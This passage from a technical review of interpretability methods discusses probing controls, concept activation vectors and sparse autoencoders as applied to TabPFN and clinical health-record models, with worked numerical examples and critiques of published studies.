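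The control can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

Tables have no direct equivalent of a recurring word, so a researcher could instead group patients by age group, sex and mode of arrival, and toss a coin to choose one label for each group. A probe of a whole layer might learn many of these labels, but a probe of one neuron can memorise very little, so this control is less important for single neurons.

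*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects to control tasks because the random version of the task is rather trivial, since the best possible model for it just memorises a list. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* found that control task accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights, so success also depends on the representation keeping the words distinguishable. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length (2020)* replaces the comparison with a single measure, how short a code the probe allows for the labels. Control tasks are still used, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, presents them as a baseline for probes.

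### An untrained network

An untrained network with the same architecture as a trained one but random weights can score surprisingly well, because random mixtures of the input columns keep much of the columns' information. If the best neuron in an untrained TabPFN matches shock as well as the best neuron in the trained one, pretraining did not produce the match.

Searching over many neurons makes it more likely that one will match a concept without having learned it. As a simplified case, suppose that each of 2,304 untrained neurons is a random weighted sum of eight uncorrelated columns. For any particular weighted sum, such as "low pressure and a fast pulse", about two of the neurons would correlate with it above 0.9 or below −0.9. With 64 uncorrelated columns, the strongest correlation would be only about 0.4. Tables with few columns are therefore especially likely to produce these chance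 matches.

The headroom method does not replace the untrained-network control. Garg proves that the ceiling applies to both trained and untrained networks, but an untrained network could still recover a large share of the headroom. Hewitt and Liang likewise treat random representations as a complement to control tasks.

Comparison with random weights would be especially interesting for TabPFN because its synthetic pretraining included no diseases. Any advantage over random weights would show that pretraining on synthetic tables helps the model represent something like a diagnosis. Both neuron studies compare their search only with other ways of picking neurons.

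### When a column already contains the code

Next, the researcher runs the same search on the raw columns, treating each of the 64 as if it were a neuron. If the best column matches a diagnosis as well as the best neuron does, the neuron may just be copying that column. This check takes almost no extra computing, and it can be useful because some columns in medical tables are made from diagnosis codes.

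For example, the column "fluid and electrolyte disorders" covers E87, the code that one of *ConceptTracer*'s neurons matches. Both neuron studies took their prediction tasks from *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning*, which turns the Boston records into ready-made tables. The disease columns appear, from their names, to follow the Elixhauser list, a standard set of about 30 conditions that researchers derive from ICD codes. The list also includes obesity (E66), depression (which includes F32), heart failure (I50), high blood pressure and several kinds of cancer.

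If the table includes the whole list, every leading concept in *ConceptTracer* has a column that covers all or a large part of it. The letters C, F and I each have several such columns, whereas Q and V, which led in the first study, have none. This pattern makes copying a serious explanation for the later results.

How much a disease column reveals about the current diagnosis depends on the dates of the records used to build it. *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score* uses another triage dataset, whose disease columns come from hospital records of the five years before the visit. If the Boston columns are built similarly, they describe the patient's history, which will often match the current diagnosis for a lasting condition such as heart failure. A column that included codes from the current visit would be much worse, because it could contain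 the diagnosis itself.

The E87 neuron's weaker match with E86 (loss of body fluid) doesn't rule out copying, because the column covers both codes and a copy of it could show the same gap. Suppose 10% of patients with a history of these disorders get E87 at this visit, compared with 1% of other patients, while the figures for E86 are 4% and 2%. The column would then match E87 much better than E86, even though it doesn't distinguish between them in any single patient. The researchers could check this by computing the column's own scores for both codes. The neuron's gap would need another explanation only if it were clearly wider than the column's.

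Another good check is to test the neuron only on patients for whom the column is 0. If it still picks out new cases of E87 among them, it must be using other information, perhaps age or kidney disease.

### When the activations carry the prediction

A "severity" neuron, which follows the predicted outcome, will match any diagnosis that is more common among patients with that outcome.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients go to intensive care, and 20 of them are in shock. Of the other 900, nine are in shock. A neuron active for exactly the 100 intensive-care patients would be active for 20 of the 29 patients in shock (69%) and 80 of the 971 others (8%). Its AUC for shock would be 0.80, even though it wouldn't separate the intensive-care patients who are in shock from those who aren't.

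The usual remedy is to score the neuron separately for patients with and without the outcome. In this example, both AUCs would be 0.5. This isn't quite enough for TabPFN, because the model doesn't receive a new patient's outcome, so its activations can only carry a prediction of it. Among patients who went to intensive care, those who looked much sicker on arrival would have a higher predicted risk and would probably be in shock more often, so a neuron that tracked risk would still match shock within that group. A better test compares patients whose predicted risk is nearly the same.

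Shuffling labels can help show whether a probe's score is meaningful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* used probes to predict whether a language model's hidden state would lead to success. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe might only have detected the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with average AUC gaps of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models. A researcher could run a similar test on TabPFN by sorting patients into narrow bands of predicted risk and shuffling the shock labels within each band.

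This test can be too strict. If the network detects shock and raises the predicted risk because of it, then comparing patients with the same predicted risk removes part of the effect of shock. A neuron that fails the test could therefore still be a shock neuron, although any neuron that passes is more than a copy of the prediction. Finding out whether a failing neuron detects shock or only copies the prediction requires changing its activation and checking how the prediction responds.

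Research on concept bottleneck models offers a quicker check. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compare how much information a model's learned concept and the true concept label each have about the outcome. If the learned concept has more, information about the outcome has leaked into it. In one experiment, the outcome was true if either of two concepts was true. When they trained the model with little weight on getting the concepts right, its value for the first concept resembled the outcome more than the concept. Similarly, if a supposed shock neuron has far more mutual information with transfer to intensive care than the code R57 does, it is probably closer to a severity neuron.

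This check applies to some of the earlier results. In *ConceptTracer*, F and F32 rank highest for transfer to intensive care. Mutual information ignores direction, so if people who come for depression seldom need intensive care, a neuron that tracked low risk would match them. Garg's results for TabPFN-3 have a related weakness, because the model was trained to predict the difference between LUMO and HOMO. A representation that contained only this difference could still predict each level to some extent, so part of the 69% and 82% might come from the training target. Garg could measure this by adding the difference to the baseline.

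### New patients, and the number of pairs

Researchers also need to score a neuron on patients they didn't use to choose it, because the best score among thousands of neurons is usually partly due to luck. If a diagnosis had 100 cases and 4,608 independent neurons were all unrelated to it, the best of them would still have an AUC of about 0.61 on the patients used to choose it, and about 0.50 on new patients.

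*ConceptTracer* kept its test patients out of the context rows, but that doesn't make a neuron's score reliable if the researchers choose and score the neuron on the same test patients. They would have to split the test set in half, search for neurons in one half and score the chosen ones in the other. All visits by one person should go into the same half, or a neuron that responds to a frequent visitor's unusual history could score well in both. Garg uses separate sets of rows to train the probes, choose between them and evaluate the choice. In the chemistry experiment, identical molecules always went into the same set.

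Correcting for the number of neuron–concept pairs guards against the same kind of luck by requiring a smaller raw p-value when more pairs are searched. Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of their two p-values by twice the number of pairs. This accounts for the search within one prediction task, but they ran four. Their two significant results had corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006, so both would still be significant if multiplied by four, provided the assumptions behind the p-values hold. The correction doesn't protect against the other problems. A neuron that copied the depression column would have a tiny p-value after any correction, and it would score just as well on new patients.

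### Does it matter if the input contains the concept?

One could object that this sets the wrong standard. A neural network only transforms its input, so anything it represents was in some sense already in the input. On this view, finding a concept in a single neuron is informative even if a column contains it, because a network doesn't have to keep a column's information in one neuron.

Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which discs change colour during play. The moves determine the board, so the input contains the answer. Garg's baseline was a summary of which player had placed each disc, ignoring all later colour changes. It gave the right state for 81% of the squares, while a linear probe of the network's activations reached 99%. The network had evidently computed most of the colour changes, which can't be read directly from the list of moves.

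A similar argument applies to TabPFN. A new patient's target position starts with only a dummy label, so if a neuron there matches depression, attention must have moved that information in. If the neuron also matches few other concepts, the network keeps the information fairly separate, though it could have spread it over all 192 coordinates. This would help someone who wants to monitor or edit what the model represents about a patient.

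Claims about where and how the network stores information need their own comparisons. An untrained network also moves information to the target position, so the trained network should concentrate the concept in one neuron more than an untrained one does. The neuron's score should also be a large fraction of the whole layer's score. In the invented example, the neuron's 0.15 is a little over half of the layer's 0.27.

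*ConceptTracer*'s neurons may well meet this standard for depression or obesity. But the standard is lower than "high-level concept" suggests, because the network could meet it by copying a column's values into a neuron. A better test of whether a model trained on synthetic tables can put together a diagnosis on its own would use a concept that has no column, such as shock, and require the neuron to predict it better than blood pressure and heart rate do.

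## Finding a direction for a concept defined by examples

A layer can contain a concept that none of its neurons reveals alone. Suppose two neurons both become more active the sicker a patient is, but shock also raises neuron A and lowers neuron B by the same amount. Their activations for eight invented patients might be:

| Patients | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in shock | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
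| In shock | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Neuron A has an AUC of only 0.63 for shock, and neuron B is equally weak in the opposite direction. Subtracting B from A removes their shared severity signal and separates the two groups perfectly. The direction for shock in the plane of the two activations is (0.71, −0.71). A search of single neurons, like the one by Knauer and Rodner, would find two mediocre severity neurons here and miss shock.

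### From examples to a vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find a concept's direction from examples. To find "striped" in an image classifier, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network and record one layer's activations. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The method doesn't change the network, and the network's training data doesn't need labels for stripes.

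*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes both the classifier and a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. For the eight patients, the averages are (5, 3) with shock and (4, 4) without. The difference is (1, −1), the same direction as before.

Kim and colleagues also measure whether moving along this direction would change the prediction. Let a be the activations for an input x, v the concept activation vector with length 1, and h the rest of the network, which turns a into a score for some class. The sensitivity is

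S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient, which contains the effect of a tiny increase in each neuron on the score. If the gradient for one patient is (0.5, 0.1), the sensitivity to shock is 0.71 × 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.28, so a little more "shock" would raise the predicted risk. If it is (0.3, 0.3), the sensitivity is zero. The rest of the network then responds only to the sum of the two neurons, which is severity, even though anyone could read shock from their difference.

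Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, summarises these sensitivities for a whole class:

TCAV = (inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

A score of 0.8 for shock and intensive care would mean that moving towards shock raised the predicted risk for 80% of the patients who went to intensive care.

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on four networks trained on photos with a caption written in the image, using a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2.

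The score counts the sign of each sensitivity but ignores its size, which is a bigger problem for simple networks. If h is linear, the gradient is the same for every patient, so the score is either 0 or 1, however small the effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as one reason scores can vary a lot between repeated runs.

Even a random set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A linear classifier can also fail, for example if a concept occupies two separate regions of the activation space. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of medical image analysis, lists this problem and sensitivity to the choice of examples among TCAV's limitations.

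### Conditions on columns in TabNet

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, applied TCAV to tables by defining concepts as conditions on columns, so that a program could pick out the example rows. They tested TabNet, a neural network for tables that uses attention to choose columns at each of several steps. Their score averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones, so it can be negative.

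They began with an invented table of a million training rows in which only columns X1 and X2 determined the class. A row belonged to class 1 if X1 and X2 had opposite signs and to class 0 if they had the same sign. This is an XOR problem, so neither column predicts the class by itself. Four of their six concepts were the possible combinations of signs, such as "X1 > 0 and X2 < 0". The other two, "X5 > 0" and "X10 < 0", were irrelevant to the class.

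As intended, the two combinations with opposite signs had positive scores for class 1 and negative ones for class 0, and the other two combinations had the reverse. For "X5 > 0" and "X10 < 0", the linear classifiers did no better than guessing, so Pendyala and Choi discarded the vectors. The input contained both conditions, but the classifiers could not detect them from the activations, presumably because TabNet had learned to ignore columns X5 and X10.

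This is good evidence that the method can tell relevant columns from irrelevant ones, but weaker evidence that TabNet represents each combination of signs. Every row with "X1 > 0 and X2 < 0" belongs to class 1, so a vector that tracked only the predicted class would identify all of these rows and correctly reject two thirds of the others. If half the rows had this combination, the vector's accuracy would be 83%. Training a classifier to separate the two combinations within class 1 would be a stricter test.

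They then used the Adult data, a table of people's work and background used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their concepts, ordered from the group with the highest share of low earners to the lowest, were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. The TCAV scores followed the same order. A table of incomes by group would have given this order too, so the result mainly confirms that the method works.

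In another experiment, they trained several TabNets on altered versions of the data, with different gaps between the shares of women and men predicted to earn more than $50,000. As the gap approached zero, the difference between the scores for "female" and "male" did too.

### Rows that could not exist

Pendyala and Choi also tried generating the example rows instead of taking them from the data. When they drew each column's value independently and uniformly from its range, the accuracy of the linear classifiers varied widely, and the vectors were unreliable. Rows from CTGAN, a network trained to produce realistic tables, gave nearly the same scores as real rows.

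They attribute the failure to broken correlations. In real data, people under 25 rarely have doctorates and are often unmarried, but in uniformly drawn rows age is unrelated to everything else. To check this, they repeated the test on the XOR table, whose columns are already independent, and uniformly drawn rows worked well there.

The explanation is plausible, but uniform sampling also changes the distribution of values within each column, which could be why the vectors failed. In the Adult data, for example, capital gains are zero for most people but go up to 99,999, so uniform sampling would give almost everyone a large gain. Shuffling the real values of each column separately would break the correlations between columns but keep each column's distribution. If the vectors still failed, that would be much stronger evidence for Pendyala and Choi's explanation.

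In either case, examples for medical tables should come from real patients. Someone who enters a low blood pressure and a fast pulse, then fills the other columns at random, may be measuring how the network reacts to impossible patients.

### Turning hospital admissions into concepts

Two years earlier, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) applied TCAV to medical records in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. Their data came from 47,296 adults in MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive-care patients. Their model was a recurrent neural network, which updates its activations with each hour of a patient's history. It predicted whether the patient would develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.80.

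Each concept had rules for selecting a concept group and a control group of admissions. "Antibiotics" was a stand-in for infection, since sepsis can damage the kidneys. "Nephrotoxicity" (kidney damage caused by a drug) was based on NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that includes naproxen. The acute kidney injury concept was deliberately circular because it was also the model's target, and a method that couldn't find that target would be of little use.

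| Concept | Concept group | Control group | Accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | Healthy kidneys, then at least moderate injury | No injury | 89%, 82%, 76% |
| Nephrotoxicity | NSAID, then injury | Injury without an NSAID | 80%, 66%, 60% |
| Antibiotics | Antibiotic, then injury | Injury without an antibiotic | 61%, 65%, 63% |
| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | 49%, 50%, 51% |

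The accuracies are for vectors built from the 24 hours before the injury. For the control patients without an injury, Mincu and colleagues used a randomly chosen hour as the end point.

They also matched the groups, so that a vector for nephrotoxicity would not simply reflect the age of people who take painkillers. They described each patient by age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to the injury, and whether the patient died in hospital. After putting these on a common scale, they chose the control patients that minimised

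Σ over pairs Σ over k |z_k(concept patient) − z_k(control patient)|

where z_k is the value of characteristic k. A standard procedure, the Munkres algorithm, finds the pairing with the smallest total. Choosing the closest control for each patient in turn could leave the last few with very poor matches.

To test for chance, they resampled the data 100 times and shuffled the concept and control labels ten times for each resample, which gave 1,000 results from classifiers trained on shuffled labels. A vector counted as significant only if both its accuracy and its AUC beat these results with p < 0.05. Every concept except sex met this threshold.

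The test is easy to pass for nephrotoxicity because the researchers formed the groups using the patients' medication, which was also in the model's input. A rule that checked the drug record would therefore separate the groups without any network. The fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% fits a network that receives the drug as an input and gradually discards it. In Garg's terms, the drug columns would set a floor so high that the vector would have no headroom.

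The sex concept was a fairer test, because the model did not receive the patient's sex. Mincu and colleagues included it because an earlier model of the same kind had performed worse for women. They warn that the null result does not prove their model ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong. Their model performed about equally well for both sexes, with AUCs of 0.86 for women and 0.84 for men.

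The time window mattered for the other concepts as well. A vector built only from the hour of the kidney injury reached 91% accuracy in layer 1 on similar hours, but on whole admissions of new patients it identified only about 30% of the hours in the injury group. The test labelled every hour of these admissions as "injury", including hours when the kidneys were still healthy, so some of the hours counted as errors were probably classified correctly.

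### Encoded, present and influential

Mincu and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to run together when a classifier finds a concept:

- The concept is **encoded** if a linear classifier can separate the concept group from the control group better than chance.
- It is **present** in a patient if that patient's activations point towards the concept. The measure is (a · v) / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Mincu and colleagues apply it to the change in activations over the previous 24 hours.
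- It is **influential** if moving the activations along v changes the prediction, which is what the sensitivity S measures.

In the two-neuron example, shock is encoded because A − B separates the groups. It is present in the patient with activations (8, 6) and absent in the one with (7, 7). Its influence depends on the rest of the network. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.3), shock has no influence on either patient's prediction.

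Mincu and colleagues used 10,000 synthetic time series to show that a network can encode a concept without that concept influencing a given prediction. Two independent concepts each affected five of the ten inputs and one of two outcomes, and a single network predicted both outcomes. The vector for concept 1 was about 90% accurate in every layer, so the network clearly encoded the concept. But its prediction of outcome 2 was sensitive only to concept 2.

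The hospital results were less clear. Acute kidney injury was influential at every point they examined, as expected for the model's own prediction target. In one patient, the concept's presence began to rise about 48 hours before the injury, along with the predicted risk. Antibiotics also influenced the predictions. Nephrotoxicity had a small influence with no clear pattern. Its presence rose before the kidney injury, but it rose almost as much in control patients who had not taken the drugs, so the vector probably also captured part of the approaching injury.

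A concept's presence in the activations did not always coincide with the event that defined it. One patient's activations moved towards "antibiotics" shortly before the kidney injury, some time after the drugs were given. Mincu and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors do not simply detect an input. The delay also makes the concept's name less certain, because a vector that responds some time after the drug is given may reflect worsening illness more than infection.

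A neuron score, such as the mutual information between a neuron and the code R57, is evidence only that the neuron encodes the concept. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged one patient also needs evidence that the concept was present for that patient and influenced the model's output.

### The control group is half of the definition

Mincu and colleagues compared patients with kidney injury who had taken NSAIDs with patients with kidney injury who had not. If they had used patients with healthy kidneys as controls, the vector would mostly have pointed towards kidney injury, making the painkillers appear to have a strong influence.

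In the two-neuron example, suppose the patients in shock are also sicker than the controls, with activations of (4, 2), (6, 4), (8, 6) and (10, 8). Their average is now (7, 5), and subtracting the controls' average of (4, 4) gives (3, 1). This vector mostly measures severity. It ranks the very ill patient at (7, 7), who is not in shock, above the patient in shock at (4, 2). With equally sick controls, the difference would be (1, −1) again. A linear classifier would find (1, −1) even with the less sick controls, but it can also use severity when the activations are noisy.

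Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that random images made poor controls when they looked for vectors for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, in a model that detects melanoma from skin images. With random images as controls, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the controls were images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure.

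Accuracy improved, but the vectors were stranger. The vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should be opposites, now had a cosine similarity of 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The vector for regular vessels had zero or negative similarity with those for all the remaining concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vessel vectors resemble each other because they share a control group, so both partly represent "has visible vessels". They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

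Subtracting the same control average from two concepts' average activations can make the resulting directions similar even if the concepts are unrelated. If the three averages were orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

When the question is how two concepts differ, Kim and colleagues recommend using one as the control for the other. For shock, the choice might look like this:

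| Concept group | Control group | Likely meaning of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Random other visits | Shock, mixed with severe illness and old age |
| Shock | Equally ill patients of the same age | What sets shock apart from other severe illness |
| Shock with an infection | Infection without shock | Circulatory failure in infected patients |
| Cardiogenic shock | Other kinds of shock | A failing heart as the cause |

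Matching helps only with the characteristics it includes. Matching on severity can also remove part of shock itself, and so can comparing patients with the same predicted risk.

Good controls do not help if two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles, using images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. TCAV still gave "red" a high score, because the vector for "red" was similar to the one for "triangle". In hospital data, low blood pressure and shock would be at least as hard to separate.

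They also found that scores for the same concept can disagree between layers. They could detect the concept "cross" with more than 93% accuracy in every layer they tested, but its influence was positive in one layer and negative in the next. They recommend computing vectors for several layers and checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, such as low or negative similarity for opposites.

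### What changes for an in-context model

Pendyala and Choi trained a network for a single dataset, as did Mincu and colleagues, so a patient's activations depended only on that patient's data. Researchers have since applied concept activation vectors to pretrained models in other fields. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), for example, applied TCAV to a model of brain recordings. Researchers have trained linear probes for arithmetic on TabPFN and computed a direction for multiplication, but no published study seems to have used TCAV to test the model for diagnoses.

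For TabPFN, the sensitivity formula has to include the context rows D, which affect both the activations of the new patient x and the rest of the computation:

S(x; D) = ∇h(a(x; D); D) · v_D

The vector v_D is specific to one fit, so concept and control patients should go through the same fit. As with other probes, they should be rows to be predicted. If the patients in shock came from one fit and the controls from another, the classifier could separate them by differences between the two fits' context rows, without detecting shock.

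Kim and colleagues redraw the random examples to check that a vector is stable. With TabPFN, a researcher should also redraw the context rows and build a new vector each time. Comparing the accuracies and sensitivities from these fits is safer than reusing one vector in all of them. Gupta and colleagues found that probes trained on pooled fits of TabPFN v2 performed poorly.

The researcher also has to decide which activations to use. *When, Where, How* (2026), which studies how to choose context rows, averages TabPFN's row representations over several runs with different preprocessing. This may describe the row better, but no single run contains the averaged activations, so the researcher can't compute a gradient at that point. Knauer and Rodner turned off the averaging, which avoids the problem.

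In TabPFN v2, blood pressure could also reach the prediction through its own cell in a later layer, so zero sensitivity at the target position in an early layer does not rule out an influence. This should be less of a problem in TabPFN-3, because its in-context layers have a single position per row (*Closing the Context Gap*, 2026).

In these models, a concept's influence on a prediction also depends on the context rows, so a TCAV score for TabPFN would describe the model together with one hospital's records. Biloš and colleagues describe the final step of TabPFN v2 as a vote among the labels of the context rows, weighted by attention. Moving a patient's activations towards shock may therefore change which earlier patients' labels count most. If most earlier patients in shock went to intensive care, the predicted risk should rise. If the context rows come from a hospital that treats shock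 in the emergency department, the same movement could lower it.

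## Naming the features a model has learned by itself

Researchers must choose a concept before they can look for it with a concept activation vector. They can also work in the opposite order, first splitting the activations into parts that recur across patients and then checking which human concept, if any, fits each part. They usually do the splitting with a sparse autoencoder.

### One encoding by hand

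An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, which in this case is a layer's activation vector h. A common version has two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, K)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activations h by a matrix, adds a bias and sets all but the K largest results to zero, which gives z. The decoder uses z to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Each entry of z is a learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the layer.

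The list z is usually longer than h because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a dataset may contain many concepts but a single item contains few of them. A long list with few active entries should therefore suit the data. Another version of the method replaces TopK with a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, that grows with the total activity in z.

In the earlier example, a layer had two neurons and represented three concepts with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has learned exactly these directions, with zero biases and K = 1, and that a patient's activations are (−0.9, 1.6).

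| Learned feature | Calculation | Result | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × (−0.9) + 0 × 1.6 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.87 × 1.6 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 3 | −0.5 × (−0.9) − 0.87 × 1.6 | −0.94 | 0 |

Only one learned feature is active, and from it the decoder returns 1.84 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−0.92, 1.60). This is almost the original vector, in which both neurons were active.

The method works less well for a patient who has concepts 1 and 2 together, with activations (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives these two features nearly equal values, 0.50 and 0.51, and TopK drops one. If the two concepts usually occurred together, training would probably produce a separate feature for the pair. Medical concepts often occur together, so this is likely to matter for patients' records.

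### FlatASCEND, from tokens to patterns

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied the method to FlatASCEND, a health-record sequence model with 14.5 million parameters. Each token is one event in a patient's history, such as a prescription for warfarin (a blood thinner) or a troponin result in the highest fifth (a sign of heart damage). They trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points in the network. Each autoencoder turned 384 activations into 3,072 learned features, 16 of which could be active at a time. The same eightfold expansion would give 1,536 features for a layer of the 12-layer TabPFN.

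The features changed a good deal between the input and layer 6. These are the results for INSPECT, a dataset of about 19,000 outpatients:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active for a single kind of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of kinds of token per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features active in only one category of event | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from token detectors to clinical concepts. The result for layer 0 was almost guaranteed, because layer 0 is the input and a dictionary of 3,072 entries has room many times over for the 220 tokens in the model's vocabulary for this dataset. The result for layer 6 is more interesting, but a broad feature isn't necessarily abstract. Attention mixes earlier events into each position, so a feature could be active at thirty kinds of token because the patient had taken warfarin earlier.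 An untrained network would also mix events, so comparing it with the trained one would show how much of the increase comes from training.

Still, 61.9% of layer-6 features had more than 80% of their activations in a single category, such as laboratory results, drugs or diagnoses. How meaningful this is depends on how common each category is. If most tokens were laboratory results, a feature that activated at random would also favour that category.

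Some individual features look convincing. Feature 696 was active for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which intensive-care staff use together to sedate patients on a ventilator. Feature 2187, the strongest single predictor of death, was active for high troponin, a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. But feature 31 tracked a single laboratory result, a normal sodium level, even in layer 6.

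These features may not reappear in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations. Sainsbury and colleagues trained three autoencoders, each from a different random start, and matched their features by direction. Only 21% of the layer-6 features had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in all three, compared with 42% at layer 0. They therefore advise treating individual features as illustrations and warn against using them as markers of disease.

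### Prediction before the outcome is obvious

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested how well the learned features predict death. They averaged each patient's features over the record and trained a logistic regression on the averages, then did the same with the original activations and with token counts.

A complete record can reveal the outcome, because its last entries may include comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment. The fairer test uses only an early part of the record, which Sainsbury and colleagues call a leakage-safe window. The table gives the AUC for the complete record and for the early window.

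| Data | Part of the record | Learned features | Original activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT | 1 year, for a 3-year outcome | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| eICU | All | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV | All | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| INSPECT | All | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

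The learned features did best on complete records and lost their lead in every early window. On MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, they did worse than token counts, although the INSPECT test had only 41 deaths. A sparse autoencoder is good at isolating distinct events, so its advantage on complete records may come from picking out those that reveal the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues left the token that marks a death out of the token counts. If that token remained in the sequences given to the model, a single learned feature for it could explain most of the 0.998 result.

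On complete records, the features were also much worse than the original activations at predicting length of stay, with an R² of 0.133 against 0.673 in INSPECT. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that sparse features keep discrete events but lose gradual quantities. However, more active features should preserve more of the original information, yet allowing 128 instead of 16 lowered the R² further, to −0.152. This is worse than predicting the average stay for everyone, so part of the problem is probably that the regression overfitted its 3,072 inputs.

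In principle, the features can't contain any information that the activations lack, since the encoder computes them from the activations. Peng and colleagues cite a test on 113 text-classification tasks in which a classifier trained on sparse features did not beat one trained directly on a language model's activations. They argue that this is a poor reason to abandon sparse autoencoders, because the researcher in such tests already knows which concept to look for. They are more useful for listing concepts that nobody specified. On this view, someone who wants to know whether FlatASCEND represents sepsis should train an ordinary probe.

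A name is more convincing if removing the feature has the effect that the name implies. Warfarin slows clotting and so raises a blood measure called INR. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off features that were active for high INR and checked whether the link between warfarin and INR weakened in the histories that FlatASCEND generates. Replacing h with its imperfect reconstruction would have disturbed everything else, so they added only the difference:

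h_new = h + W_dec(z_new − z)

Here z_new is z with the chosen features set to zero. This reduced the unintended disturbance by a factor of about 86. In three of four experiments, including one with the older method, the effect was 1.8 to 3.1 times the average for randomly chosen features. But in one of those three the link became stronger instead of weaker, and no effect fell outside the range for random features. "High INR" therefore still only describes when these features are active.

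### An ontology distinct from ICD?

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, trained sparse autoencoders on a model of MIMIC-IV event sequences and used a language model to interpret the features. It reports that the model has learned a clinical ontology, or system of categories, distinct from ICD. It also reports that the features are organised by prevalence, and that some single features are candidate matches for known syndromes, which are groups of signs that tend to occur together. Features for syndromes seem to build on simpler features in earlier layers, a link the researchers examined with activation patching.

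The abstract does not define "distinct", and the strength of the claim depends on the definition. One way to measure it is to find the best single ICD code for each feature and count how many features match poorly. Features could match poorly just because the model divides one code among several of them. Another way is to group features that are active in the same patients and compare the groups with ICD chapters. A group that contained all kidney disease would differ from the chapters, because diabetic kidney disease has a code under E, with diabetes, while other chronic kidney disease is under N, but few doctors would find that group strange. If the researchers compared the language model's descriptions with ICD code titles, some of the difference could be wording.

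According to the same abstract, the features align with held-out ICD phenotypes, which are patient groups defined by diagnosis codes. This alignment is compatible with a distinct ontology if the phenotypes combine codes from several parts of ICD. It suggests that the model differs from ICD more in how it groups diagnoses than in which diagnoses it represents.

Any such measure also needs a baseline, which researchers can get by applying it to pairs of dictionaries from the same model. If only a fifth of features recur between autoencoders, as in FlatASCEND's layer 6, two such dictionaries may differ from each other almost as much as either differs from ICD.

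The method may also explain the organisation by prevalence. An autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error, and describing common patterns accurately reduces that error more than describing rare ones. We would therefore expect it to give more features to high blood pressure than to a rare metabolic disease, whatever the model itself does.

### Splitting a feature, and nesting the dictionary

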